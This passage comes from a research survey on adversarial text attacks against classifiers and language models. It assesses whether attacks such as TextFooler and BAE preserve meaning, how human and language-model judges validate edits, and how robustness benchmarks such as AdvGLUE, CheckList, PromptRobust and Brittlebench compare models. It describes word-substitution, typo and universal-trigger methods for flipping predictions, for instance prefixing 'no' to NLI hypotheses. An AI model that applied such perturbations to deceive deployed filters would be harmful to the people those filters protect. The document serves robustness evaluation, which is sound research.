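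### Tightening the limits

Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler's edits preserve meaning, grammar and the label people would assign. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports that people classified the genetic attack's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues suspected that "similar" was the wrong word, because people tend to call texts similar when most of the words match.

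Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and edited texts with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the standard of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

They then looked for limits that would meet this standard. Based on ratings of word pairs, they required a word similarity of 0.9, whereas the version of TextFooler they tested required only 0.5. They tried five limits for sentence similarity and chose 0.98. They also used LanguageTool to reject any edit that added an error. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three sets of reviews, and the attack mostly stopped working. The table shows success rates against BERT, including the rates when they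 dropped one of the new limits.

| Texts | TextFooler | All strict limits | No sentence limit | No word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect on the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even with a sentence similarity limit of 0.98, which sounds strict. Dropping the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

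Strict limits also reject good edits, as Hauser and colleagues object, so we can't conclude that 71% to 88% of texts had invalid edits. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems harmless, but the strict version found no successful edit for that review. Some of the edits that still succeeded under the strict limits show clear errors by BERT. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the advice as positive.

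The experiment also shows that TextFooler had looked stronger than the genetic attack because its limits were looser. When both searches used TextFooler's limits on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%. Under the strict limits they succeeded 12.0% and 10.6% of the time, a difference too small to show which was better with 1,000 reviews. The genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's.

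### Keeping the meaning or keeping the label

Hauser and colleagues took 100 single replacements from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each one in a short fragment of its text. Five workers rated whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. A replacement passed if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed, and only 3% of BAE's, even though BAE has the strictest sentence limit of the four.

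Most edited texts contain several replacements, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would pass:

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of an attack's texts with $i$ replacements, and $v$ is the share of replacements that pass. For TextFooler, $v$ is 0.24, so a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 6% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over all texts, the estimated chance is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is why the paper claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

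Nobody rated whole texts for this claim, and the formula treats replacements as independent. If good replacements tend to occur in the same texts, the formula underestimates how many texts are valid. Hauser and colleagues think it overestimates the number, because readers probably get stricter as the number of changes grows.

Workers can also misunderstand the rating question. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They were probably judging whether both words fit the sentence, and Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining the question.

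Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, instead asked 378 participants to label reviews as positive or negative. Each participant read five edited and five unedited reviews of up to 50 words, without knowing which were which. The edited reviews came from nine attacks on DistilBERT. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unedited reviews and 71.9% of the edited ones. Here are both studies' results for the four attacks they share.

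| Attack | Replacements that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews that kept the label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The studies rank the attacks in the same order, but their percentages differ widely. Both sets of percentages can be right, because an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing the correct answer. For example, replacing "intrigue" with "plots" in "sizzling with intrigue" changes the meaning, but the phrase is still praise.

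Whether a classifier made a mistake depends on the correct label of the edited text. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews are real errors, since people labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals. With roughly 200 judgments per attack, however, a gap of several points could go unnoticed. The title *BERT is Robust!* therefore goes too far, and Morris and colleagues' strict limits must also have removed many texts on which BERT was wrong. For BAE and CLARE, people's labels were right only 55.4% of the time each, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. A changed prediction on one of these texts is weak evidence of an error.

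Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the edited texts in a different class. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unedited ones. Suppose each edited text either kept its label or reversed it, and readers slip equally often on both kinds. The share of reversed texts is then

$$\frac{0.888 - 0.719}{0.888 - 0.112} \approx 22\%$$

If the damaged texts were merely unclear and readers guessed, the same calculation gives 44%. The study can't distinguish these cases because readers had no option to answer "unclear".

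The edits were also easy to notice. People judged 60% of the edited texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21% of the unedited ones. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the changed words without knowing how many there were. They suspected 87% of the edited texts with the lowest clarity rating, but only 26% of those with the highest.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed one of their findings, that people found more grammatical errors in the edited texts they took for human writing. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so a "yes" meant no errors, but the analysis may have counted it as an error. The results for individual attacks also suggest this. When people saw only the edited text, BERT-Attack had the fewest errors (24%) and CLARE the most (54%). When they saw both versions, BERT-Attack had the most added errors (55%) and CLARE the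 fewest (16%). The question about added errors doesn't have this problem, because a "yes" there meant an error. People reported added errors in 41% of edited texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 18%.

### A benchmark filtered by people

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tried to build a test set whose labels could be trusted. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from GLUE, including sentiment and inference. Most of its machine-made examples had to get through three stages:

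1. The edited text must mislead BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models.
2. It must stay close to the original. For word edits, this means changing at most 15% of the words.
3. Five trained annotators label it. At least four must agree, and their label must be the original one.

The filtering stages removed an average of 86% to 96% of successful examples, depending on the task. On SST-2, filtering reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%.

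The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its breakdown doesn't support this. The automatic stages removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any annotator saw them, including examples that misled only one model, which can still be valid. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed with each other, and about 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label. So the annotators rejected at least half of the examples they saw, but only about a quarter of those they saw had clearly changed label.

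Even that share may be too high for attacks in general. If an edit really makes a review negative, every good classifier will label it negative, so the review easily passes the first stage. Selecting edits that transfer between models therefore favors both edits that exploit shared weaknesses and edits that changed the correct answer.

After filtering, misspellings fooled models more often than synonyms did on several tasks. On MultiNLI, TextBugger, which misspells important words, had a success rate of 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

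Models did badly on the finished benchmark. A large BERT averaged 33.7 on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.8 on GLUE. Wang and colleagues had picked most of the machine-made examples because they misled BERT and RoBERTa, so the lower score doesn't show how often BERT would fail on randomly chosen valid edits. Annotators didn't check irrelevant additions, such as random web addresses or "and true is true", because Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition. That assumption is reasonable for these fixed strings, but the manual check of CatAttack's problems showed that it doesn't hold for added text in general.

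### Language models as judges

Paying five people to read every text is expensive, so some researchers now have a language model decide whether an edit kept the meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for this, and had two people judge 150 of the same examples. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

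$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, while the two people had 0.63 with each other. On this sample, the model was about as good a substitute for either person as the other person was.

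That is a modest standard. If half the pairs are equivalent, a kappa of 0.63 means that two judges disagree on about 18% of them. The people agreed more closely (0.79) on whether a model's answer was a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported, so judging whether two texts mean the same thing seems harder.

Agreement on a random sample also doesn't show that the judge would work well as a constraint during an attack. An attack that tries hundreds of edits per text is likely to find some that the judge wrongly accepts, and it keeps the ones that change the model's prediction. It would be safer to use the judge during the search and then have people check a sample of the successful edits.

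### Attackers don't need good English

An attacker may not care whether a text reads naturally. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can follow it. Similarly, a spam message full of misspellings can still sell pills. For security purposes, then, a filter's failures matter even when the text looks strange.

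The edited text must still serve the attacker's purpose, though. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack introduced names such as "Donald Hobo". Few readers would believe the story. Likewise, if an edit makes a hateful comment harmless, the filter should let it through. A security test therefore doesn't need to require natural English, but it usually has to require that the text is still spam or still hateful. The exceptions are systems whose output nobody checks against the text. If a job applicant adds gibberish to a CV and a program scores it higher, the attack has worked even though the applicant is no better qualified.

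An ungrammatical edit may not show a researcher whether a model understands reviews. One of the attacks that Morris and colleagues examined produced the phrase "while we wanting macdowell's character". A model that misclassifies a review containing this phrase may still handle ordinary English well, and human readers may misread the phrase too. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which system an attack targets and choose criteria that suit it.

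### Testing linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that the problem starts with defining robustness by a small distance. In the definition taken from image recognition, a model is robust at a text $x$ if its prediction stays the same for every $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ in the embedding space. Nearly all the points in that region correspond to no word. Even if a tester considers only real words, the region may contain both "good" and "bad", and a model would have to give the same prediction for both to count as robust. Word swaps alone also can't turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion.

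They propose testing linguistic rules instead. A rule takes a text and produces a set $S'$ of variants that contain some phenomenon, such as negation, and whose correct labels are known. The labels needn't match the original. For "the movie was good", the variants might include "the movie was not good" and "it is false that the movie is good". If $p$ is the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its performance on the variants, the model is semantically robust when

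$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \geq p - \tau$$

for some small tolerance $\tau$. In other words, it should do about as well on sentences with the phenomenon as it does in general.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates for negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm, and tested four kinds of small network trained on SST-2. The networks were about 90% accurate on the ordinary test set but only 40% to 48% accurate on negation, where guessing would give about 50%. BERT got 79% on negation, 70% on mixed opinions and 84% on sarcasm.

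They also tested networks trained to keep their predictions fixed within a small distance, but this didn't reliably help. The simplest network's accuracy on mixed opinions fell from 47% to 29%. A CNN's accuracy on negation rose from 38% to 50%, but that is still no better than guessing, so robustness to small distances evidently doesn't ensure that a network can handle "not".

However, some of the template labels are doubtful. One negation template, "This … movie is not … …", has slots for a genre, an adverb and a negative adjective, and is always labelled positive. It can produce "This thriller movie is not extremely boring", which a reviewer might well write about a fairly boring film. Some of the networks' apparent errors on negation may therefore be reasonable answers. But labelling mistakes are much easier to find in templates than in thousands of separately edited texts, because a person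 can read every template before the test begins.

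## How are models compared under perturbation?

An attack's success rate alone doesn't show which of two models is more robust, even if every edit keeps the correct label. The rate also depends on which edits the attack may make, how much of the text it may change, how often it may query the model, and how accurate the model was on the unedited text.

### Why one success rate isn't enough

*Searching for a Search Method* ran the same greedy search on 1,000 Yelp reviews with three sources of replacement words, each with its own constraints. One source was HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. Here are the success rates with no limit on queries.

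| Source of replacements | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | 39.5% | 53.0% |
| WordNet | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| HowNet | 93.2% | 98.2% |

BERT held up better than the LSTM each time, but comparing success rates from different attacks can reverse that ranking. If one paper attacked BERT with words from HowNet and another attacked the LSTM with embedding neighbours, their success rates of 93.2% and 53.0% would make the LSTM look much more robust. A very strong attack also hides differences between models. With HowNet, the gap is only 5 points because the attack succeeds on nearly every review.

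Limiting the number of queries an attack can make can reverse a ranking of models. In this invented example, the same attack runs on 100 reviews that both models classify correctly.

| Queries allowed per review | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 15% |
| 200 | 37% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% |

Model A relies on a single word in some reviews, so the attack quickly changes those predictions but makes little progress on the rest. Model B relies on several words, so the attack has to replace several of them, which takes more queries but eventually works on more reviews. Model B would be the better choice for a website that blocks users after 50 requests, and Model A would be better if attackers can download the model and query it without limit.

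The query budget also affects which attack looks strongest. An attack that ranks words by deleting each one in turn can't make any edits to a 150-word review if it only has 100 queries. On the Yelp reviews, attacks that edit words in order of importance led at small budgets, and the slower greedy and beam searches overtook them as the budget grew. *BufferSearch* (2023) reports several times as many successes as TextFooler and PWWS when queries are scarce.

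Clean accuracy matters because the success rate only covers texts that the model got right before the attack. If an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 57% and another's from 80% to 52%, its success rates are 40% and 35%. The second model looks more robust by this measure, although the first is right more often both before and after the attack.

### Worst case and average case

A tester can ask whether any allowed edit makes the model wrong, or how often a random allowed edit does. If $S(x_i)$ is the set of allowed edits of text $x_i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then the two kinds of robustness over $N$ texts are

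$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|S(x_i)|} \sum_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

If a review has 100 allowed edits and one of them makes the model wrong, the review contributes 0 to the worst-case score and 0.99 to the average score. The worst-case score matters when an attacker can keep trying edits. The average is more informative about ordinary users, who make typos without looking for the most harmful one.

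Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured both for RoBERTa on SST-2 in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They used random typos to make at least 100 versions of each text, at several degrees of perturbation.

| Degree of perturbation | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.3 | 65.5% | 0.4% |

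At the lowest degree of perturbation, RoBERTa was right about nine times out of ten, but it got at least one version wrong for almost two thirds of the texts. If its errors had been spread randomly across the versions, it would have got all 100 versions right for hardly any text ($0.901^{100} \approx 0.00003$), so the errors were evidently concentrated on some of the texts.

A long text has too many allowed edits to test them all, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured one. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the model's probabilities to choose which words to misspell. At degree 0.05, this attack lowered average accuracy more than random typos did, to 71.7%, but its worst-case accuracy was 66.3%, far above the 35.5% from random typos. They suggest that the attack covered too narrow a range of edits because it changed only the important words. A tester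 who had run only this attack would have overestimated worst-case accuracy by at least 30 points.

### What would harmless edits have done?

An attack can succeed often without a good method for choosing which words to edit. *Searching for a Search Method* tested an attack that edits words in random order but still picks the most damaging replacement for each one. With WordNet synonyms, it succeeded against BERT on 53.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with 54.3% when the attack ranked words by the effect of deleting them. With HowNet, ranking helped much more, raising the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%.

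Testers also need a baseline when they want to know whether a model reacts to one particular feature of the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a difference of about seven questions. Without that comparison, the first result would look like gender bias.

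Larger edits tend to change more answers, so a fair baseline has to change about as much text as the edit under study. Yang and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point where possible. They reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice, which had found that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. The edits had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only 5 of 120 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. The method can still detect real effects, since it found clear gender bias in a test where models guess people's occupations from their biographies.

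### Models that sample their answers

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Testers therefore have to run both the unedited and the edited prompts more than once.

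They can reduce the noise by comparing results question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly before an edit and 880 after it. If these were results on two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so the drop of 2 points could easily be chance. But the questions are the same. Let $b$ be the number that the model had right only before the edit and $c$ the number it had right only after it. The standard error is then

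$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

With $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, this is 0.6 points, and the drop is more than three times its standard error. The same calculation works for two models that answer the same questions.

Five paraphrases of each of 200 questions give less information than 1,000 independent questions, because a hard question is probably hard in every wording. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Ignoring such groups can make results look far too precise. *evalci* cites work in which standard errors that allowed for repeated answers were more than three times as large as those that didn't.

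Worst-case results need particular care because every extra edit gives the model another chance to fail, as with CatAttack's three suffixes. A model that makes independent errors at a rate of 1.5% fails at least once in three attempts 4.4% of the time and at least once in ten attempts 14% of the time. In a hundred attempts the figure is 78%, so a hundred harmless edits would appear to break most of the questions.

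Real errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the tester has to measure the baseline instead of calculating it. The tester should compare how often the model fails under at least one of ten edits with how often it fails in at least one of ten unedited runs.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) includes this kind of control in a test of language models that grade texts. Each model judges an item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. The effect of rewording is the rate at which verdicts agree between runs of the same wording minus the rate at which they agree between different wordings.

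This subtraction can make an erratic model look stable. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. The difference in agreement is then $(p - q)^2$. A model that switches completely from "yes" to "no" shows a difference of 100 points, but one that goes from 90% "yes" to 60% shows only 9. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a model on a task where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

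Another option is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses it to measure how often a model's answers to several paraphrases agree, without sampling noise. But people mostly use chatbots with sampling turned on, so the result may not describe the answers they get. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the sampling temperature just to reduce variance.

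### Three ways to build a test suite

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an idea from software testing. Their method, CheckList, starts from a list of abilities that a model should have, such as handling negation, and tests each one in up to three ways:

- A minimum functionality test uses short texts with known labels, often written from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}."
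- An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't change the prediction, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional test makes an edit with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Here are the failure rates of five sentiment classifiers on four of the tests. The first three are commercial services as they were in November 2019.

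| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Recognise a neutral sentence | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Negate praise, with neutral words in between | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

RoBERTa did best on three of these tests and very badly on the other. The bad result is partly because BERT and RoBERTa had learned only two labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The example in the last row is "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

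Developers can use these profiles to see what to fix. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. But a failure rate of 100% on a template doesn't show how often real customers write such sentences, so an average score across the tests would mean little.

Chen and colleagues tried to cover the kinds of edits more evenly by choosing eight: typos, characters that look alike, spellings that sound alike, synonyms, words proposed by a masked language model, changes of inflection, changes of syntax, and irrelevant additions. They test every model on the same kinds of edits at the same degrees of perturbation, and score each kind separately.

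Heavier edits are more likely to change the correct label. Chen and colleagues had people check texts from three attacks and found that only 20% to 32% were valid. They therefore give lighter edits more weight. If $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$ are the scores from the heaviest to the lightest degree, the program sets $V_1 = \theta_1$ and then computes

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, \theta_t$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the lightest degree of editing gets half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. RoBERTa's worst-case score for typos is 21.4. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ puts more emphasis on heavily edited texts, which they consider important in high-stakes uses. In their formula, however, a smaller $\beta$ shifts weight towards the lightest edits, which get 80% of it when $\beta = 0.2$.

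A third approach edits the instruction and leaves the task input unchanged. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied seven attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, to instructions such as a request to classify a review. The same edited instruction is used with every text in a dataset, so it works much like a universal trigger. The reviews keep their labels because they are not edited, but a bad edit can change the instruction's meaning. In a human check, at least 85% of participants found the edited instructions acceptable.

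The score is the relative loss of performance:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the edited instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

A fall from 80% to 60% is a PDR of 0.25. Word replacements caused the largest drops, with an average PDR of 0.33 for BERT-Attack and 0.31 for TextFooler. Added sentences caused drops of only 0.11 to 0.12. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which doesn't match its results. Performance dropped less when the instructions included three worked examples (0.21) than when they included none (about 0.33).

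Some of this loss may come from how Zhu and colleagues chose their instructions rather than from the attacks. They wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three that worked best. Those three owed part of their scores to luck, so almost any rewording would probably have scored a little lower. A baseline of random paraphrases would show how much of the loss this explains.

Their ranking of models is also flawed because they tested GPT-4 only with instructions optimised against ChatGPT, as attacking it directly was too expensive. GPT-4 and UL2 had the smallest average loss of the six models (0.08), followed by T5-large (0.13) and ChatGPT (0.18). But when UL2 and T5-large were given instructions transferred from ChatGPT, their average losses under the seven attacks were between −0.01 and 0.08. On this rough comparison, GPT-4 wasn't especially robust. All of these models date from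 2023 or earlier.

| | CheckList | Eight dimensions | PromptRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The task input | The task input | The instruction |
| What the tester controls | The ability under test and the expected result | The kind and degree of edit | The task inputs and their labels |
| What remains uncertain | How common the tested sentences are in practice | Whether each edited text keeps its label | Whether the edited instruction still asks for the same thing |

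### How sensitive are recent models to wording?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It applied typos, paraphrases and other edits to six multiple-choice tests. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six tests. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

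| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases had little effect on most models, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote them and made the questions clearer. Each figure is the worst result in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning, although reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three word-level edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

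Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where two nearly tied models swapped places. They ran each test only once, so their results don't show how often simply rerunning a test would have changed the ranking.

They also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, the total variance is

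$$\text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean}\big[p_i(1 - p_i)\big]$$

The first term measures differences between questions, and the second, differences between versions of the same question. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. With a single run, this term also includes random variation in the answers, so these shares are upper limits for the effect of wording.

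A model can have a high share and still score well. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time can have shares of 0% and 100%. The first fails every version of a tenth of the questions, and the second fails a tenth of the versions of every question.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by only 0.9 points, from 38.3% to 37.4%, but 13.9% of its answers didn't match. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and 19.1% of its answers didn't match.

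Wording affects labelling tasks too. For the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. With three reworded instructions, it gave the same label as under the original instruction for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Some of this disagreement may not be due to wording, because the model might also change some labels if given the original instruction again.

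*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured such a baseline for product recommendations from GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ran each of 50 prompts 30 times per model at each of two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,000 runs. Recommendations were less reproducible across paraphrases than across these reruns. Bellibatlu and colleagues also found an effect beyond ordinary noise when they tested 25 models as judges. The effect was largest when the models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next most sensitive task. But models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and when the researchers treated each company's models as a group, two of their four claims no longer held.

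Other tests found no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 prompts and on paraphrases that two other models had approved. All eight 95% confidence intervals included zero, which doesn't rule out small effects. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, compared failure rates on 50 samples before and after paraphrasing. In one of its tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68% to 76%, a net increase of four failures.

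A change of wording can also shift scores without changing which model comes first. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' writing, therefore reports the correlation between rankings separately from the average change in score. Mistral Large 4 was the most affected model, scoring 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings, though some of that spread may be random variation between its answers.

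Part of the measured sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, argue that many tests use rigid answer matching, which can count a correct answer as wrong because of its form. For example, a reworded instruction might lead a model to reply "This is a favourable review" instead of "positive". The judgment is the same, but a program that looks for the word "positive" would mark the reply wrong.

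## Why do the edits change predictions, and does retraining help?

When an edit keeps the correct answer but changes the prediction, the model may have learned a shortcut from its training data. For example, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, and a worker asked to contradict "A man is playing a guitar on stage" may well write "Nobody is playing". If enough workers do this, a model can guess "contradiction" from the word "nobody" without using the premise. Researchers call such an accidental pattern a dataset artefact.

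### Words that give away the label

Wallace and colleagues checked whether their SNLI triggers were artefacts of this kind. They measured how strongly each hypothesis word is associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{label})}$$

Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypotheses, 100,000 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 1,000 of them, of which 900 are contradictions. If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 333 would be contradictions. The observed count is 2.7 times the expected count, so the PMI is log 2.7, or 0.99.

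A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would get a higher score (log 3, or 1.10), although a single occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In the example, this lowers the score to 0.84 for "nobody" and to nearly 0 for the word that occurs once.

They then looked up ten trigger words for each label the triggers were meant to produce. All ten contradiction triggers ranked in the top 3% of words by PMI with "contradiction", and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten neutral triggers ranked in the top 2% for "neutral", but only five of the ten entailment triggers ranked in the top 5% for "entailment".

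High-PMI words also work as triggers, and finding them doesn't require a gradient search. One model got 89.5% of entailment examples right. Its accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no" in front of the hypothesis, 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Adding "no" may reverse the meaning of the hypothesis, but adding "tv" doesn't.

This experiment lacks a control, because Wallace and colleagues don't report the effect of words with average PMI. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the handwritten trigger "spaghetti" lowered accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 19.6%. Adding almost any word that isn't in the premise may make a model less likely to predict entailment, which isn't unreasonable. Artefacts probably explain which words lower accuracy most, but they may not explain why entailment is so easy to disrupt.

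Pushing predictions towards entailment is much harder. On contradiction examples, the same model wrongly answered "entailment" 5.1% of the time without a trigger, and less than 3% of the time with any of the five most damaging triggers. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, the shortcut that HANS tests for. A universal trigger can't exploit this, because the words it would have to repeat are different in every premise. They didn't test this explanation, but someone could do so by copying a few words from each premise into its hypothesis and checking whether the model answers "entailment" more often.

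### What the model looks for in a paragraph

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues calculated the PMI between each type of question and the words within four tokens of its answer. Some trigger words fit the artefact explanation. "Because" has the highest PMI of all words before the answer to a "why" question, and the "why" trigger contains it. But that trigger also contains "how", which never occurs before the answer to a "why" question in the data.

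To test the explanation, they surrounded each chosen answer with words picked at random from the ten with the highest PMI, and kept the best of 20 attempts. They also shuffled the words of the original triggers, or moved the triggers to the end of the paragraph. The table shows how often, in per cent, BiDAF returned exactly the chosen answer. The original triggers came from the search on two copies of BiDAF.

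| Question | Answer alone | High-PMI words | Original trigger | Trigger shuffled (average) | Trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 37.4 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 13.5 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 13.9 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 31.6 |

High-PMI words helped noticeably only for "who" questions, so word association explains little of the triggers' effect. However, twenty random attempts are a weak search, and a gradient search restricted to high-PMI words might have done better. Word order matters a great deal for some triggers. Shuffling the words of the "when" trigger made it less effective than the answer alone.

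One test cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?" The triggers then succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". This suggests that the model selects text of the right type, such as a date, and that the trigger makes the date it contains the best candidate. The same kind of trigger succeeds less than half the time on full questions, so the other words in the question give some protection.

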